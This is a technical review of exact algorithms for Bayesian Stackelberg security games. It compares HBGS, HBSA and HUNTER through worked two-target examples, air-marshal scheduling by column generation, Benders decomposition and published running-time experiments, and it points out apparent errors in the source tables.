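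### The order in which HBGS visits the leaves

HBGS sorts each type's actions by their bounds, highest first. The first leaf it solves combines the top action from every type's list, so that leaf has the highest bound. If the leaf is feasible, its value becomes the lower bound.

To choose the next leaf, HBGS first moves the last type to the next action on its list. If the new leaf's bound exceeds the best value so far, HBGS solves the leaf's linear program. Otherwise, it moves the previous type to its next action and returns all later types to the top of their lists. The search ends when no type yields a leaf whose bound exceeds the best value, which proves that value optimal.

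A single failed comparison can discard many leaves. The bound is a sum with one term per type. When the algorithm advances a type and resets the later ones, every term that can still vary is as large as it can be. If that leaf fails the test, so does every leaf with the same actions for the earlier types and an equal or lower term for the advanced type. With ten types and five actions each, a failure when the first type moves to its second action removes 7,812,500 leaves, four-fifths of the total.

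The order has two weaknesses. First, HBGS does not always try the leaf with the highest bound next. Suppose two types are equally likely, type 1's two actions have bounds of 10 and 9, and type 2's have bounds of 10 and 2. After the first leaf, HBGS considers the one that keeps type 1's action and changes type 2's, which has a bound of 6. The leaf that changes only type 1's action has a bound of 9.5 but comes later. If the first leaf is worth 5, HBGS solves the leaf with the bound of 6, which it might have skipped if it had solved the 9.5 leaf before it.

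The second weakness is that the search has no lower bound for comparison when the top leaf is infeasible. Suppose there are ten types with five actions each, and no commitment can induce the favourite actions of the first two types together. All 390,625 leaves that contain this pair are infeasible, and HBGS-D would solve them one by one. If the two types share a restricted game, HBGS-F finds the conflict with one linear program and skips those leaves.

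The published pseudocode also sorts all the leaves by their bounds. No computer could sort 5^50 leaves, and the search does not need this step because it uses only the separate lists. In the binary tree, however, the lists contain assignments for whole groups and can become very long. Each half of a game with 50 types and five actions has 5^25, or about 3 × 10^17, assignments, and Jain and colleagues do not explain how their program stored the lists.

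### The two-target game

The single-type games in the example need two linear programs each.

| Type | Attacks | Allowed x1 | Best x1 | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target 1 | 0 to 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.667 |
| 1 | Target 2 | 2/3 to 1 | 2/3 | −0.333 |
| 2 | Target 1 | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Target 2 | 1/2 to 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Target 1 is first on both types' lists. Weighting the two types' payoffs by 0.84 and 0.16 and adding them gives a bound for each leaf of the full game. For the leaf where both types attack Target 1, the bound is 0.84 × 0.667 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.64.

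| Type 1 attacks | Type 2 attacks | Bound | True value | What HBGS does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | Target 1 | 0.64 | 0.5 | solves it |
| Target 1 | Target 2 | 0.56 | 0.5067 | solves it |
| Target 2 | Target 1 | −0.20 | infeasible | skips it |
| Target 2 | Target 2 | −0.28 | −0.33 | skips it |

The first leaf gives a lower bound of 0.5. The second leaf's bound of 0.56 is higher, so HBGS solves it and gets a value of 0.5067. Type 2 has no more actions to try, so the algorithm moves type 1 to Target 2 and returns type 2 to Target 1. That leaf's bound of −0.20 is below 0.5067, so the search ends without evaluating the fourth leaf.

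HBGS solved two linear programs in the full game and four in the restricted games, for a total of six, while Multiple LPs needs only four. HBGS-D cannot solve fewer than Multiple LPs on any game with two types and two actions, because the single-type games alone take as many linear programs as enumeration. In general, the single-type games take S · J linear programs, so HBGS-D solves fewer in total when it skips more than S · J leaves. With ten types and five actions, the single-type games take 50 linear programs and the full game has 9,765,625 leaves, so HBGS-D will almost certainly solve fewer than enumeration.

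The same game also shows how pairing types tightens the bounds. Suppose a third type appears half the time, and types 1 and 2 make up the other half in the same proportions as before. The original game is now a restricted game in a larger tree. It supplies exact values of 0.5 and 0.5067 for the two solved leaves, and the old bounds of −0.20 and −0.28 for the other two. In the larger game, the pair now contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the bound of every assignment in which types 1 and 2 both attack Target 1, instead of 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32.

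The list still contains the infeasible assignment, in which type 1 attacks Target 2 and type 2 attacks Target 1, because HBGS removes only assignments it has proved infeasible. Solving that leaf in the small game would have taken one more linear program. If the third type made the leaf look promising, HBGS might have to solve a linear program for each of the third type's actions to rule it out in the larger game.

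### Running times

Jain and colleagues compared HBGS with DOBSS and Multiple LPs on games with random payoffs, averaging each result over 30 games and stopping any run after 24 hours. With six types and 30 actions per player, a game has 729 million assignments. HBGS-F solved these games in 231 seconds, and DOBSS took 12,593.8 seconds, or about three and a half hours. HBGS-D and Multiple LPs did not finish.

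The comparison with DOBSS is less clear than the factor of 55 suggests. Jain and colleagues report that DOBSS could not solve games with five types and 30 actions in 24 hours, which is hard to reconcile with their report that it solved six types in three and a half hours. According to Yin and Tambe, these experiments used GLPK, a free solver. A weaker integer-programming solver handicaps DOBSS more than HBGS, because DOBSS relies on the solver's branch and bound, while HBGS does its own and uses the solver only for linear programs.

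With five actions per player, HBGS-F could handle many more types.

| Types | Assignments | HBGS-F, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8 million | 0.41 |
| 20 | 9.5 × 10^13 | 16.33 |
| 30 | 9.3 × 10^20 | 239.97 |
| 40 | 9.1 × 10^27 | 577.49 |
| 50 | 8.9 × 10^34 | 3,321.68 |

Neither DOBSS nor Multiple LPs solved any of these games with more than 20 types within 24 hours. Jain and colleagues' table has two errors. Its caption gives 30 pure strategies per type, but the text gives five, and four of the five counts are powers of five. The remaining count, for ten types, is 9.7 × 10^7, which is ten times too high. Jain's doctoral dissertation, *Thwarting adversaries with unpredictability* (2013), repeats both errors.

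From 10 to 50 types, the number of assignments rises by a factor of about 10^28 and the running time by a factor of about 8,100, so the time grew roughly as the number of types to the power 5.6. This is plausible for games with five leader actions, where the number of feasible assignments grows at most as the fourth power of the number of types and each linear program also gets larger. The table does not show that HBGS could handle 50 types with many more leader actions.

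Yin and Tambe could not reproduce the result for 50 types. They ran HBGS-F and DOBSS with the commercial solver CPLEX 12 on games with five actions per player, and neither algorithm solved a 50-type game within an hour. Both also needed more than 30 minutes for games with ten types and 13 actions. Yin and Tambe attribute the discrepancy to the change of solver, but a better solver should not make HBGS slower. The original average of 3,322 seconds is just under an hour, so a modest slowdown would have pushed many games over the limit, though hardly all. Differences in the programs or in the random payoffs may also have contributed.

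### What the deeper tree buys

The binary tree of HBGS-F scaled better than the flat tree of HBGS-D on games with five types and 10 to 50 actions. HBGS-D spent almost none of its time on restricted games, because it has only five and each has one type. HBGS-F spent almost 40 per cent of its time on them and was still much faster overall. Solving its restricted games removed infeasible combinations and tightened the bounds, so the full game had far fewer leaves to solve.

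The 40 per cent also gives a rough estimate of how few leaves of the full game the search solves. With 30 actions, the restricted games for five types contain at most about 29,000 assignments in total. If linear programs account for most of the running time, the remaining 60 per cent is enough to solve about 43,000 more, which is fewer than 0.2 per cent of the full game's 24.3 million leaves.

Jain and colleagues do not say how to choose the best tree, but Jain's dissertation reports two experiments on this question. Both use HBSA, a version of the algorithm for scheduling problems.

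### Scheduling air marshals

The US Federal Air Marshals Service assigns marshals to schedules, which are sets of flights that one marshal can take in sequence. A joint schedule gives each marshal a schedule or leaves the marshal idle. A game with 100 flights, three flights per schedule and ten marshals can have 100,000 schedules and about 3 × 10^43 joint schedules. Each joint schedule is a leader action, so the linear program at a leaf has too many variables to write down.

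*Security Games with Arbitrary Schedules*, by Jain, Kardeş and colleagues, uses a small example to show why coverage probabilities alone do not solve the problem. Three marshals protect five flights, and each marshal can fly one of five schedules: flights 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 5, or 5 and 1. No flight may have two marshals. At most four flights can have a marshal at any time, because two schedules that do not overlap use four flights, and the third marshal cannot fill a schedule with only the fifth. The earlier program ERASER-C nevertheless gives every flight a coverage probability of 1, since three marshals on two flights each seem to be enough for five flights.

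The defender in this example earns 1 if a marshal is on the attacked flight and −5 otherwise, and the attacker earns the opposite. The defender's best strategy is to play the five possible joint schedules with equal probability. Each flight then has a marshal 80 per cent of the time, and the defender's expected payoff is −0.2, whereas the payoff calculated from ERASER-C's coverage would be 1.

Jain, Kardeş and colleagues solve such problems with ASPEN, an algorithm for a single attacker type. It uses column generation, the part of branch and price that adds leader actions one at a time. The procedure repeats these steps:

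1. Solve the linear program with only the joint schedules found so far. This is the master problem.
2. Read off a price for each constraint, the amount by which the optimum would rise if the constraint were slightly looser. The prices determine how much extra cover on each flight would be worth.
3. Find the joint schedule with the highest total worth. This is the slave problem.
4. If that joint schedule would raise the defender's payoff, add it and return to the first step. Otherwise the current solution is optimal over all joint schedules, including those the program never generated.

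In one leaf of the five-flight example, the attacker chooses flight 1. All flights have the same payoffs, so he chooses it only if no other flight has less cover. If the program starts with the joint schedule that leaves out flight 1, each round adds a schedule that leaves out a different flight.

| Joint schedules in use | Probability that flight 1 has a marshal | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
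| 1 | 0 | −5 |
| 2 | 1/2 | −2 |
| 3 | 2/3 | −1 |
| 4 | 3/4 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 4/5 | −0.2 |

Suppose two joint schedules are in use, one leaving out flight 1 and the other flight 5. Covering either flight then has equal value under the prices, so any joint schedule that covers both is worth adding. This small game needs all five joint schedules, but large games need only a small share of theirs. In tests with 200 flights, 1,000 schedules and ten marshals, there were up to 2.6 × 10^23 joint schedules, and ASPEN generated between 510 and 941 on average, depending on the number of flights per schedule.

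ASPEN treats the slave problem as a flow through a network. Each marshal is a unit of flow that starts at a source and follows a path through the flights of one schedule, and an extra path carries idle marshals. The cost of passing through a flight reflects the value of covering it, so the minimum-cost flow corresponds to the most useful joint schedule. Many paths can include the same flight, but each flight can have at most one marshal, so the paths can't be chosen independently. This makes the slave problem harder than an ordinary flow problem, and finding the defender's best strategy under general scheduling constraints is NP-hard even with one attacker type.

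HBSA (Hierarchical Bayesian Solver for Security games with Arbitrary schedules) combines this method with the tree of restricted games. It searches the same way as HBGS but solves each leaf by column generation. The master problem has a set of best-response constraints for each attacker type. The slave problem stays the same size because the value of covering a flight is the sum of its values across the types.

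### Results for HBSA

Jain and colleagues tested three versions. HBSA-F uses the binary tree, and HBSA-D solves one exact game per type. HBSA-O also treats the types one at a time but replaces the exact games with a quick relaxation that ignores most of the scheduling constraints. No earlier algorithm could solve these games with several types, so they compared the three versions only with one another. The defender had one marshal for every ten targets, and the time limit was again 24 hours.

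HBSA-F was the fastest throughout. With five types and 70 targets, it took less than five hours, while the other two versions did not finish. In the tests with 50 targets and two to six types, only HBSA-F could solve the games with six. HBGS-F reached far more types, 50, but with only five actions, whereas each attacker type here has 50 or 70. A game with six types and 50 targets has 15.6 billion assignments, and the search must run a separate round of column generation at every leaf it reaches.

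In his dissertation, Jain compared the binary tree with a tree of depth two on games with eight types. The depth-two tree skips pairs and builds two four-type games directly from the single-type games. In a separate experiment, he kept the binary tree and changed which types were neighbours in it. He measured how similar two types were by comparing the defender's best coverage against each type alone. The table shows the results for 20 targets.

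| Tree | Time on restricted games | Total time | Leaves solved in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth two, random order | 107 s | 2,288 s | 184,763 |
| Binary, random order | 15 s | 1,054 s | 88,422 |
| Binary, similar types together | 12 s | 1,028 s | 80,781 |
| Binary, dissimilar types together | 21 s | 2,578 s | 160,502 |

The full game has 25.6 billion leaves, so even the slowest version solved only a tiny fraction of them. In the first two rows, solving the full game took about 12 milliseconds per leaf with either tree. The binary tree is therefore faster almost entirely because it solves fewer leaves.

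With 10 and 15 targets, the depth-two tree was faster. Jain attributes this to the time the binary tree spends solving more restricted games, which matters more when the full game is small. At 20 targets, however, the binary tree also spent less time on restricted games, 15 seconds against 107. Its four two-type games have at most 400 assignments each, while each four-type game has 160,000. Computing bounds from the two-type games took much less time than those bounds saved in the four-type games. The bounds also improved the lists that the four-type games passed up the tree, because an assignment that a restricted game skips keeps its earlier bound.

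Grouping similar types more than halved the running time at 20 targets. Jain attributes this to tighter bounds, because the defender can optimise better against two similar opponents. Grouping similar types probably also makes more pairs of actions infeasible. Two types with identical payoffs always have the same best responses, so apart from ties only 20 of their 400 pairs of actions are feasible, and the restricted game can discard the rest. Two very different types can have many more feasible pairs, which leaves more work for the full game.

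### Easy and hard test games

Most of these experiments used games in which the defender has few guards, which are comparatively easy. Jain, Leyton-Brown and Tambe, in *The Deployment-to-Saturation Ratio in Security Games*, measure the supply of guards as their number divided by the number beyond which another would no longer help. Jain's dissertation reports that random games are hardest when this ratio is about 0.5, and that the 2011 comparison of HBGS with DOBSS and Multiple LPs covered only ratios between 0.10 and 0.20.

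The peak appeared with every algorithm tested. In games with two attacker types and 15 targets, Multiple LPs, DOBSS and HBGS all took longest with eight guards, a guard-to-target ratio of 0.53, where Multiple LPs needed 27.9 seconds. Two types are too few to show how HBGS would perform on hard games with many types, where good bounds matter most.

Security agencies are also likely to care most about games near the peak. In tests with 50 targets and payoffs between −10 and 10, at a ratio of 0.5 the optimal strategy earned the defender 5.07 more than a simple randomised patrol, but only 0.21 more when there were enough guards for every target.

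## How can the search compute a tighter upper bound at every node?

HBGS computes its bounds before the main search and does not revise them. Fixing type 1's action restricts the leader's commitments, which may also lower what it can earn from the other types, but HBGS still adds the same bounds for them. HUNTER (Handling UNcerTainty Efficiently using Relaxation), which Yin and Tambe published in 2012, instead solves a linear program at every node, taking into account every action fixed so far. This program is the relaxation whose value in the two-target game is 0.56, the amount the defender could earn by signalling to each type separately. Yin and Tambe derived it from the geometry of the leader's payoff.

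### The leader's payoff against one type

Let v_s(x) be the leader's expected payoff when it commits to x and type s plays a best response. The leader wants the x that maximises Σ_s p_s v_s(x). Each v_s is linear wherever the type's response stays the same, and it can jump where the response changes. In the two-target game, as x1 increases, v_2 rises to 0.5 at x1 = 1/2, drops to 0 when type 2 switches to Target 2, and then falls to −1.

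Yin and Tambe consider all pairs (x, u) in which u is at most v_s(x), the leader's payoff against type s when playing x. The set of these pairs is the union of J convex sets with flat sides, one for each follower action. This union is usually not convex, so a linear program cannot search it directly, but it can search the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the union. Egon Balas had shown how to describe the hull of such a union with linear constraints.

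The construction splits the commitment x into J parts, one for each action of the follower. In the notation of DOBSS, z_s(i, j) is the share of x_i that goes to the part for action j, and q_s(j) is the total weight of that part:

```
Σ_j z_s(i, j) = x_i,   Σ_i z_s(i, j) = q_s(j),   Σ_j q_s(j) = 1,   z_s(i, j) ≥ 0
Σ_i z_s(i, j) C_s(i, j) ≥ Σ_i z_s(i, j) C_s(i, k)   for every j and k
u ≤ Σ_i Σ_j z_s(i, j) R_s(i, j)
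```

Dividing each part by its weight gives a commitment, and the second line requires j to be a best response to that commitment. The last line averages the leader's payoffs over the parts.

Let w_s(x) be the highest u that the hull allows at x. It is the lowest concave function (one whose graph never bends upwards) that is at least v_s everywhere. In the two-target game, w_1(x) is x1 when x1 ≤ 2/3 and 4 − 5·x1 when x1 > 2/3, and w_2(x) is x1 when x1 ≤ 1/2 and 2 − 3·x1 when x1 > 1/2.

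| x1 | v_1 | w_1 | v_2 | w_2 | True expected payoff | Payoff in the relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.472 | 0.536 |
| 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 | −0.333 | 0 | 0.5067 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.064 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At x1 = 2/3 the defender's true payoff against type 2 is −1/3, but the hull allows 0, which is a weighted average of the payoffs from two commitments. At x1 = 1/2, which has weight 2/3, type 2 attacks Target 1 and the defender gets 1/2. At x1 = 1, which has weight 1/3, he attacks Target 2 and the defender gets −1. With the same weights, the average commitment is x1 = 2/3. The signalling scheme for type 2 had the same two parts.

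### One hull for each type

With a single type, the relaxation is exact because the highest payoff in the hull is at a corner, and every corner belongs to one of the original pieces.

With several types, a hull of the whole game would also be exact, but it would need J^S pieces, one for each assignment. Yin and Tambe instead build a separate hull for each type and require only that all the hulls share the same x. The relaxation is a linear program that maximises Σ_s p_s w_s(x), and its size grows with N · J · S. Its value is an upper bound because w_s is never below v_s. The bound can be too high because each type may split x differently, although the leader can play only one commitment against all of them.

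The published program assumes that the leader's payoff u is non-negative, and a footnote removes this assumption by writing u as the difference of two non-negative variables. Without that change, the program would exclude the commitment x1 = 1 from type 2's hull, since the leader's payoff there is −1, and the bound for the two-target game would be 0.5, below the true optimum. Adding a constant to all the leader's payoffs also solves the problem and does not change the best commitment.

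### Best-first search

HUNTER keeps the open nodes in a queue sorted by upper bound and expands the node with the highest bound first. It picks a type that has no action yet, creates one child for each of that type's J actions, and solves the relaxation for each child. It discards any child whose bound is no better than the best value found so far and adds the others to the queue.

Each relaxation also returns a commitment x, and HUNTER computes the followers' true responses to it. This takes little time and gives a lower bound at every node, whereas HBGS has no lower bound until it reaches a feasible leaf.

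In the two-target game, the search has three nodes:

| Node | Allowed x1 | Upper bound | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 0 to 1 | 0.56 at x1 = 2/3 | true value of x1 = 2/3 is 0.5067 |
| Type 2 attacks Target 1 | 0 to 1/2 | 0.5 | discarded |
| Type 2 attacks Target 2 | 1/2 to 1 | 0.5067 | equals the lower bound, so the search ends |

HUNTER finds the optimal commitment at the root and needs the other two nodes only to prove that no better one exists. The lower bound at the root depends on how the evaluation handles type 1's indifference between the targets at x1 = 2/3. A program that computes x1 as 0.6666666667 and then picks the strictly best response would send type 1 to Target 2 and report a lower bound of −0.33. Since optimal commitments usually lie on such borders, the evaluation has to treat payoffs that differ only by a rounding error as equal.

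HUNTER chose type 2 for branching because of the weights q_s(j) in the root solution. If every type had all its weight on one action, the solution would be feasible in the original game and therefore optimal. The search accordingly branches on the type whose weights are furthest from that state, as measured by their entropy:

```
−Σ_j q_s(j) · log q_s(j)
```

The entropy is 0 when one action has all the weight and highest when all actions have the same weight. At the root, type 1 has weights 1 and 0, so its entropy is 0. Type 2 has weights 2/3 and 1/3, so its entropy is 0.64 in natural logarithms.

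The rule ignores how likely each type is. HUNTER would choose a type with a probability of 0.001 and its weight split evenly between two actions (entropy 0.69) before a type with a probability of 0.3 and weights of 0.8 and 0.2 (entropy 0.50). Fixing the rare type's action might hardly move the bound. A rule that multiplied p_s by the difference between w_s(x) and v_s(x) would measure each type's contribution to the error directly, and HUNTER already computes w_s(x) and v_s(x).

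### Bounds below the root

When HUNTER fixes type s to action j, it constrains x with the inequalities that make j a best response for s. It applies the same inequalities to every part into which another type's hull divides x. The hulls are therefore taken over a smaller region and fit the true payoffs more closely.

Suppose HUNTER had branched on type 1 first. If type 1 attacks Target 1, x1 can be at most 2/3, so type 2's hull can no longer use the commitment x1 = 1. The worst commitment it can still include in its average is x1 = 2/3, where the defender gets −1/3 from type 2. The bound for this node drops from 0.56 to 0.5067, which is exact. A general-purpose solver applied to MIP-p-G, the integer program with the same root relaxation, would fix q_1 but still let type 2's parts range over all commitments. Its bound would stay at 0.56, and it would have to branch again.

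When HUNTER fixes a type's action, the program must add the inequalities and also remove that type's other actions from his hull. If type 2 must attack Target 2, x1 is at least 1/2, but at x1 = 1/2 he is indifferent. With the inequalities alone, his hull would still contain the point where he attacks Target 1 and the defender earns 1/2, so the bound would remain 0.56. The published pseudocode adds only the inequalities, but Yin and Tambe report a bound of 0.506 for this node, which is possible only if the other actions are removed.

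### Benders decomposition

The relaxation has polynomial size, but solving it thousands of times can still be slow. With five actions per player and 200 types, it has about 5,000 variables z_s(i, j). It also grows with depth in the search tree, because each inequality that HUNTER adds applies to all J parts of all S types. Fixing ten types with five actions each adds 40 inequalities, which become 40,000 constraints across the 1,000 parts.

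Once x is fixed, however, the types have nothing to do with one another, and each w_s(x) is a small linear program of its own. Benders decomposition uses this structure. A master problem contains only x and one payoff variable u_s for each type, 205 variables in the example above. It starts without the hulls, so its u_s are too optimistic, and the method corrects them step by step:

1. Solve the master problem to get a commitment x and an estimate u_s for each type.
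2. Compute the true hull value w_s(x) for each type in a separate subproblem.
3. If every estimate equals the hull value, the relaxation is solved. Otherwise, for each type with too high an estimate, add a constraint that rules the estimate out, and return to the first step.

The constraints come from linear programming duality. The dual of type s's subproblem gives a linear function of x that equals w_s at the current commitment and is at least w_s everywhere. A Benders cut requires u_s to be at most this function, which removes the wrong estimate without removing any point of the hull. A hull can have a huge number of such cuts, but the method usually needs only a few near the optimum. Benders decomposition can also require cuts for commitments that make a subproblem infeasible. HUNTER does not need them, because every type has a best response to every commitment.

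In the two-target game, suppose the master problem starts with the limit u_s ≤ 1, the defender's highest payoff. All commitments then look equally good, so the solver might return x1 = 1.

| Round | x1 | Master's value | w_1 and w_2 | New cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1, −1 | u_1 ≤ 4 − 5·x1, u_2 ≤ 2 − 3·x1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | u_1 ≤ x1, u_2 ≤ x1 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 0.56 | 0.667, 0 | none |

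Cuts from one node remain valid in its children because each cut gives an upper bound on the leader's payoff for every commitment the parent allows, and a child allows only some of those commitments. HUNTER therefore starts each child's master problem with the parent's cuts.

For the node where type 2 attacks Target 1, the four inherited cuts and the limit x1 ≤ 1/2 give a master value of 0.5. This is below 0.5067, so HUNTER could discard the node without solving any subproblems. The pseudocode passes the best value found so far to the routine that solves the relaxation, presumably to allow this. For the node where type 2 attacks Target 2, the inherited cuts give 0.56 at x1 = 2/3. One new cut, u_2 ≤ 1 − 2·x1, lowers this to 0.5067 and solves the node.

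### The root bounds compared

| Method | Upper bound at the root | Linear programs in the two-target game |
|---|---|---|
| DOBSS | 1 | 5 or 7 |
| HBGS-D | 0.64 | 6 |
| HUNTER | 0.56 | 3 |
| True optimum | 0.5067 | 4 with Multiple LPs |

The last column counts each of HUNTER's relaxations as one program. Benders decomposition solves each relaxation through several smaller programs, so HUNTER does more work than Multiple LPs in a game of this size.

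HUNTER's root bound is never higher than HBGS-D's. HBGS-D adds up the best payoff against each type separately, as if the leader could choose a new commitment for each. HUNTER adds up the hull values at a single x, where each hull's value is at most its maximum. In the two-target game, HBGS-D uses x1 = 2/3 against type 1 and x1 = 1/2 against type 2, while HUNTER must use the same x1 for both.

HUNTER's bound can be tighter or looser than that of HBGS-F, which solves games with groups of types. Suppose we split each type in the two-target game into two identical halves, making four types. HUNTER's bound is still 0.56. HBGS-F's bound is 0.64 if identical halves are in the same group, and 0.5067 if each group has one half of type 1 and one half of type 2. HBGS-F has to solve smaller versions of the same NP-hard problem to get these bounds, while HUNTER solves a linear program.

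A linear program of polynomial size can't be tight on every game, and HUNTER's bound is poor on the games that encode the independent set problem. One example is the graph with 100 vertices and three edges at each, where the optimum is at most 0.5 but the relaxation of DOBSS gives at least 0.97. Suppose the leader plays every vertex with probability 1/100. For the type that belongs to vertex v, the three neighbours of v go in the part for action B, and the other 97 vertices, including v, go in the part for action A. Within the part for A, the leader plays v with probability 1/97, so the follower's payoff is 100/97 from A and 1 from B. The follower is therefore willing to play A, and the leader's payoff in that part is 1. The same holds for every type, so HUNTER's bound at the root is also at least 0.97.

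### Running times

Yin and Tambe tested HUNTER on games with payoffs drawn uniformly between −100 and 100, averaging over 30 games on a 2.8 GHz computer with 2 GB of memory. HUNTER took 17.7 seconds on the games with 50 types and five actions that HBGS-F and DOBSS could not solve within an hour, and 108.3 seconds on those with ten types and 13 actions.

They then raised the number of types to 200, still with five actions, and compared best-first search with depth-first search, which follows one branch to the bottom before trying another. Each time per node in this table is the total time divided by the number of nodes.

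| Types | Best-first, seconds | Nodes | Per node | Depth-first, seconds | Nodes | Per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7 | 21 | 0.27 | 4.5 | 33 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 17.7 | 316 | 0.06 | 29.7 | 617 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 178.4 | 1,596 | 0.11 | 32.1 | 3,094 | 0.01 |
| 150 | 405.1 | 2,628 | 0.15 | 766.0 | 5,468 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 1,143.5 | 5,328 | 0.21 | 2,323.5 | 11,049 | 0.21 |

The depth-first time of 32.1 seconds for 100 types is almost certainly a misprint. It would mean that depth-first search handled nodes ten times as fast as best-first search at 100 types, but at about the same speed at 50, 150 and 200 types. It would also contradict Yin and Tambe's statement that best-first search is faster when there are many types. A time of about 321 seconds, or 0.10 seconds per node, would fit, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. Apart from this entry, depth-first search explored about twice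 as many nodes as best-first search on the larger games and took about twice as long.

From 50 to 200 types, the number of nodes grew roughly as the square of the number of types and the time per node grew roughly linearly, so the running time grew roughly as the cube. Yin and Tambe compare the 5,328 nodes HUNTER visited at 200 types with the 5^200, or about 10^140, leaves of the full tree, which overstates the savings because hardly any of the leaves are feasible. With five leader actions and 200 types, the follower's indifference hyperplanes divide the commitments into at most 6.7 × 10^11 regions, and HUNTER still visited fewer than one node for every 100 million of them.

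Another experiment removed parts of the algorithm. On games with 50 types and five actions, HUNTER took 14.0 seconds on average, while a version that branched on a random type and did not pass down Benders cuts took 51.5 seconds. A version with the entropy rule but no inherited cuts was in between, so both features helped. The table's average for games of the same size is 17.7 seconds, which gives an idea of how much averages vary between sets of runs.

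The two features together account for a speedup of about 3.7 times, and best-first search for about 2 times. HUNTER was at least 200 times as fast as HBGS-F and DOBSS at 50 types, so most of its advantage must come from the relaxation and from solving it quickly. No experiment separates these two causes, which would require a version of HUNTER with a weaker bound and another that solves the relaxation as one large program.

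### How far the comparison holds

HUNTER's advantage at 50 types doesn't depend on HBGS-F's unexplained failure in these tests. Jain and colleagues reported a time of 3,322 seconds with a different solver, and HUNTER was still almost 190 times as fast. Differences between 2011 and 2012 computers could not explain a gap that large.

At ten types the order is reversed, with HBGS-F originally taking 0.41 seconds and HUNTER 5.7. HUNTER spent more time per node at ten types than at 50, so much of the 5.7 seconds was probably fixed start-up time. The choice of algorithm hardly matters for games this small, since both finish within seconds.

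Runtime depends more on the number of actions than on the number of types. Games with ten types and 13 actions took six times as long as games with 50 types and five actions. All the games with more than ten types had five actions per player, so the experiments show that HUNTER scales well when only the number of types grows, which is the easier case in theory. They barely test the hard case, in which leader actions and types grow together.

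Random payoffs may also help HUNTER. Its root bound exceeds the optimum by exactly the gain from signalling to each type separately. In experiments, Xu and colleagues found that this gain was smaller when payoffs were independent, as in the HUNTER tests, than when they were partly opposed, as in security games. Casorrán and colleagues, by contrast, measured smaller root gaps in security games than in general games. The two results are hard to compare because those gaps are percentages of an optimum that depends on the scale of the payoffs.

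### Later work on the same relaxation

HUNTER's bound has had more influence than its search. Casorrán and colleagues credit the relaxation of MIP-p-G to Yin and Tambe and reach it by a different route. They start from the best-response constraint with the large constant M:

```
Σ_i x_i (C_s(i, k) − C_s(i, j)) ≤ M · (1 − q_s(j))
```

Multiplying both sides by q_s(j) removes M, because q_s(j) is 0 or 1 and so q_s(j) · (1 − q_s(j)) is always 0. Replacing x_i q_s(j) with z_s(i, j) on the left then gives the constraint in the hull. This is called the reformulation-linearisation technique. The large constant M therefore comes from how DOBSS states the problem, and the problem itself doesn't require it.

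The security version was already implicit in HUNTER. Yin and Tambe allow x to be any vector in a polytope, not only a probability distribution, and allow payoffs with a constant term. A security game fits this form, with x as the vector of coverage probabilities. In that case, HUNTER's relaxation is the same linear program as the relaxation of MIP-p-S, which Casorrán and colleagues derived in 2019 by eliminating the placement variables.

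Casorrán and colleagues solved MIP-p-G with the commercial solver Gurobi, using Gurobi's own branching and cuts, and did not run HUNTER. Gurobi benefits from decades of engineering in general integer programming, while HUNTER tightens every type's hull each time it fixes an action. It is an open question which matters more on games with dozens of types, because the tests of MIP-p-G stopped at six types for general games and those of MIP-p-S at 12.

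Researchers continued to use Benders cuts after HUNTER. Casorran Amilburu added cuts from the tight relaxation to the small program D2 before branching, and in 2021 *Benders Decomposition based algorithms for general and security stackelberg games* found that this worked better than adding cuts throughout the tree. That finding does not transfer directly to HUNTER, which generates cuts at every node. When D2 is the program at each node, the solver has a bound even without new cuts, and extra cuts make its linear programs slower. HUNTER's master problem contains only cuts, so without new ones it would miss the effect of the action it has just fixed.

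*A Survey of Decision Making in Adversarial Games* (2022) lists Benders decomposition and both ways of adding cuts among the main approaches to Stackelberg games, but not HUNTER. Research since then has concentrated on games with too many leader actions to list. Bustamante-Faúndez and colleagues, who tested at most six attacker types, describe an algorithm by Lagos and colleagues that combines MIP-p-G with branch and price. It computes bounds for branching using Lagrangian relaxation, which moves difficult constraints into the objective with a penalty. The algorithm was designed for Bayesian games, but the published results cover only one attacker, the case in which the relaxation is already exact.

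The recent method most similar to HUNTER's decomposition comes from general bilevel optimisation, which studies problems with another optimisation problem among their constraints. Flocco, Schiewe and Gabriel (2026) consider one leader and many followers, each of whom solves a linear program. As in HUNTER, fixing the leader's decision makes the followers' problems independent, so the method solves one problem for each follower. It nests one Benders decomposition inside another, chooses cuts that reduce the number of outer rounds, and uses parallel computing. HUNTER's subproblems are also independent, so a computer with many processors could solve the 200 subproblems of a 200-type game at once. The master problem and the number of nodes would then limit the speed.

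Yin and Tambe's 2012 runs are still the main evidence on exact solutions for games with 50 to 200 types, because Casorrán et al. and Bustamante-Faúndez et al. tested far fewer types. The 2012 runs took up to 19 minutes on a computer with 2 GB of memory. Most of that time goes into proving optimality, so a leader who accepts a small error can stop much earlier.

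## How much running time does a permitted error save?

A leader can choose a small acceptable loss e in advance and stop the search once no commitment can beat the best one found by more than e. Jain and colleagues tried this with HBGS, and Yin and Tambe with HUNTER. On the largest games for which they give running times, this made the search 4 to 18 times faster.

### The stopping rule

Let L be the value of the best commitment found so far and V* the true optimum. The search stops when no unexplored leaf has an upper bound above L + e, so L is then within e of V*.

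The proof uses a leaf that attains V*. If the search has solved that leaf, L equals V* because L is the highest value found. If the search has not solved it, V* is at most the leaf's upper bound, which is at most L + e. In both cases, V* ≤ L + e.

The unexplored leaves include those the search discarded. Their bounds were at most e above the best value at the time, and the best value can only rise, so they still satisfy the condition at the end. The proof requires only that the upper bounds are valid and that L is the true value of an actual commitment, so it holds however the search computes the bounds or orders the nodes.

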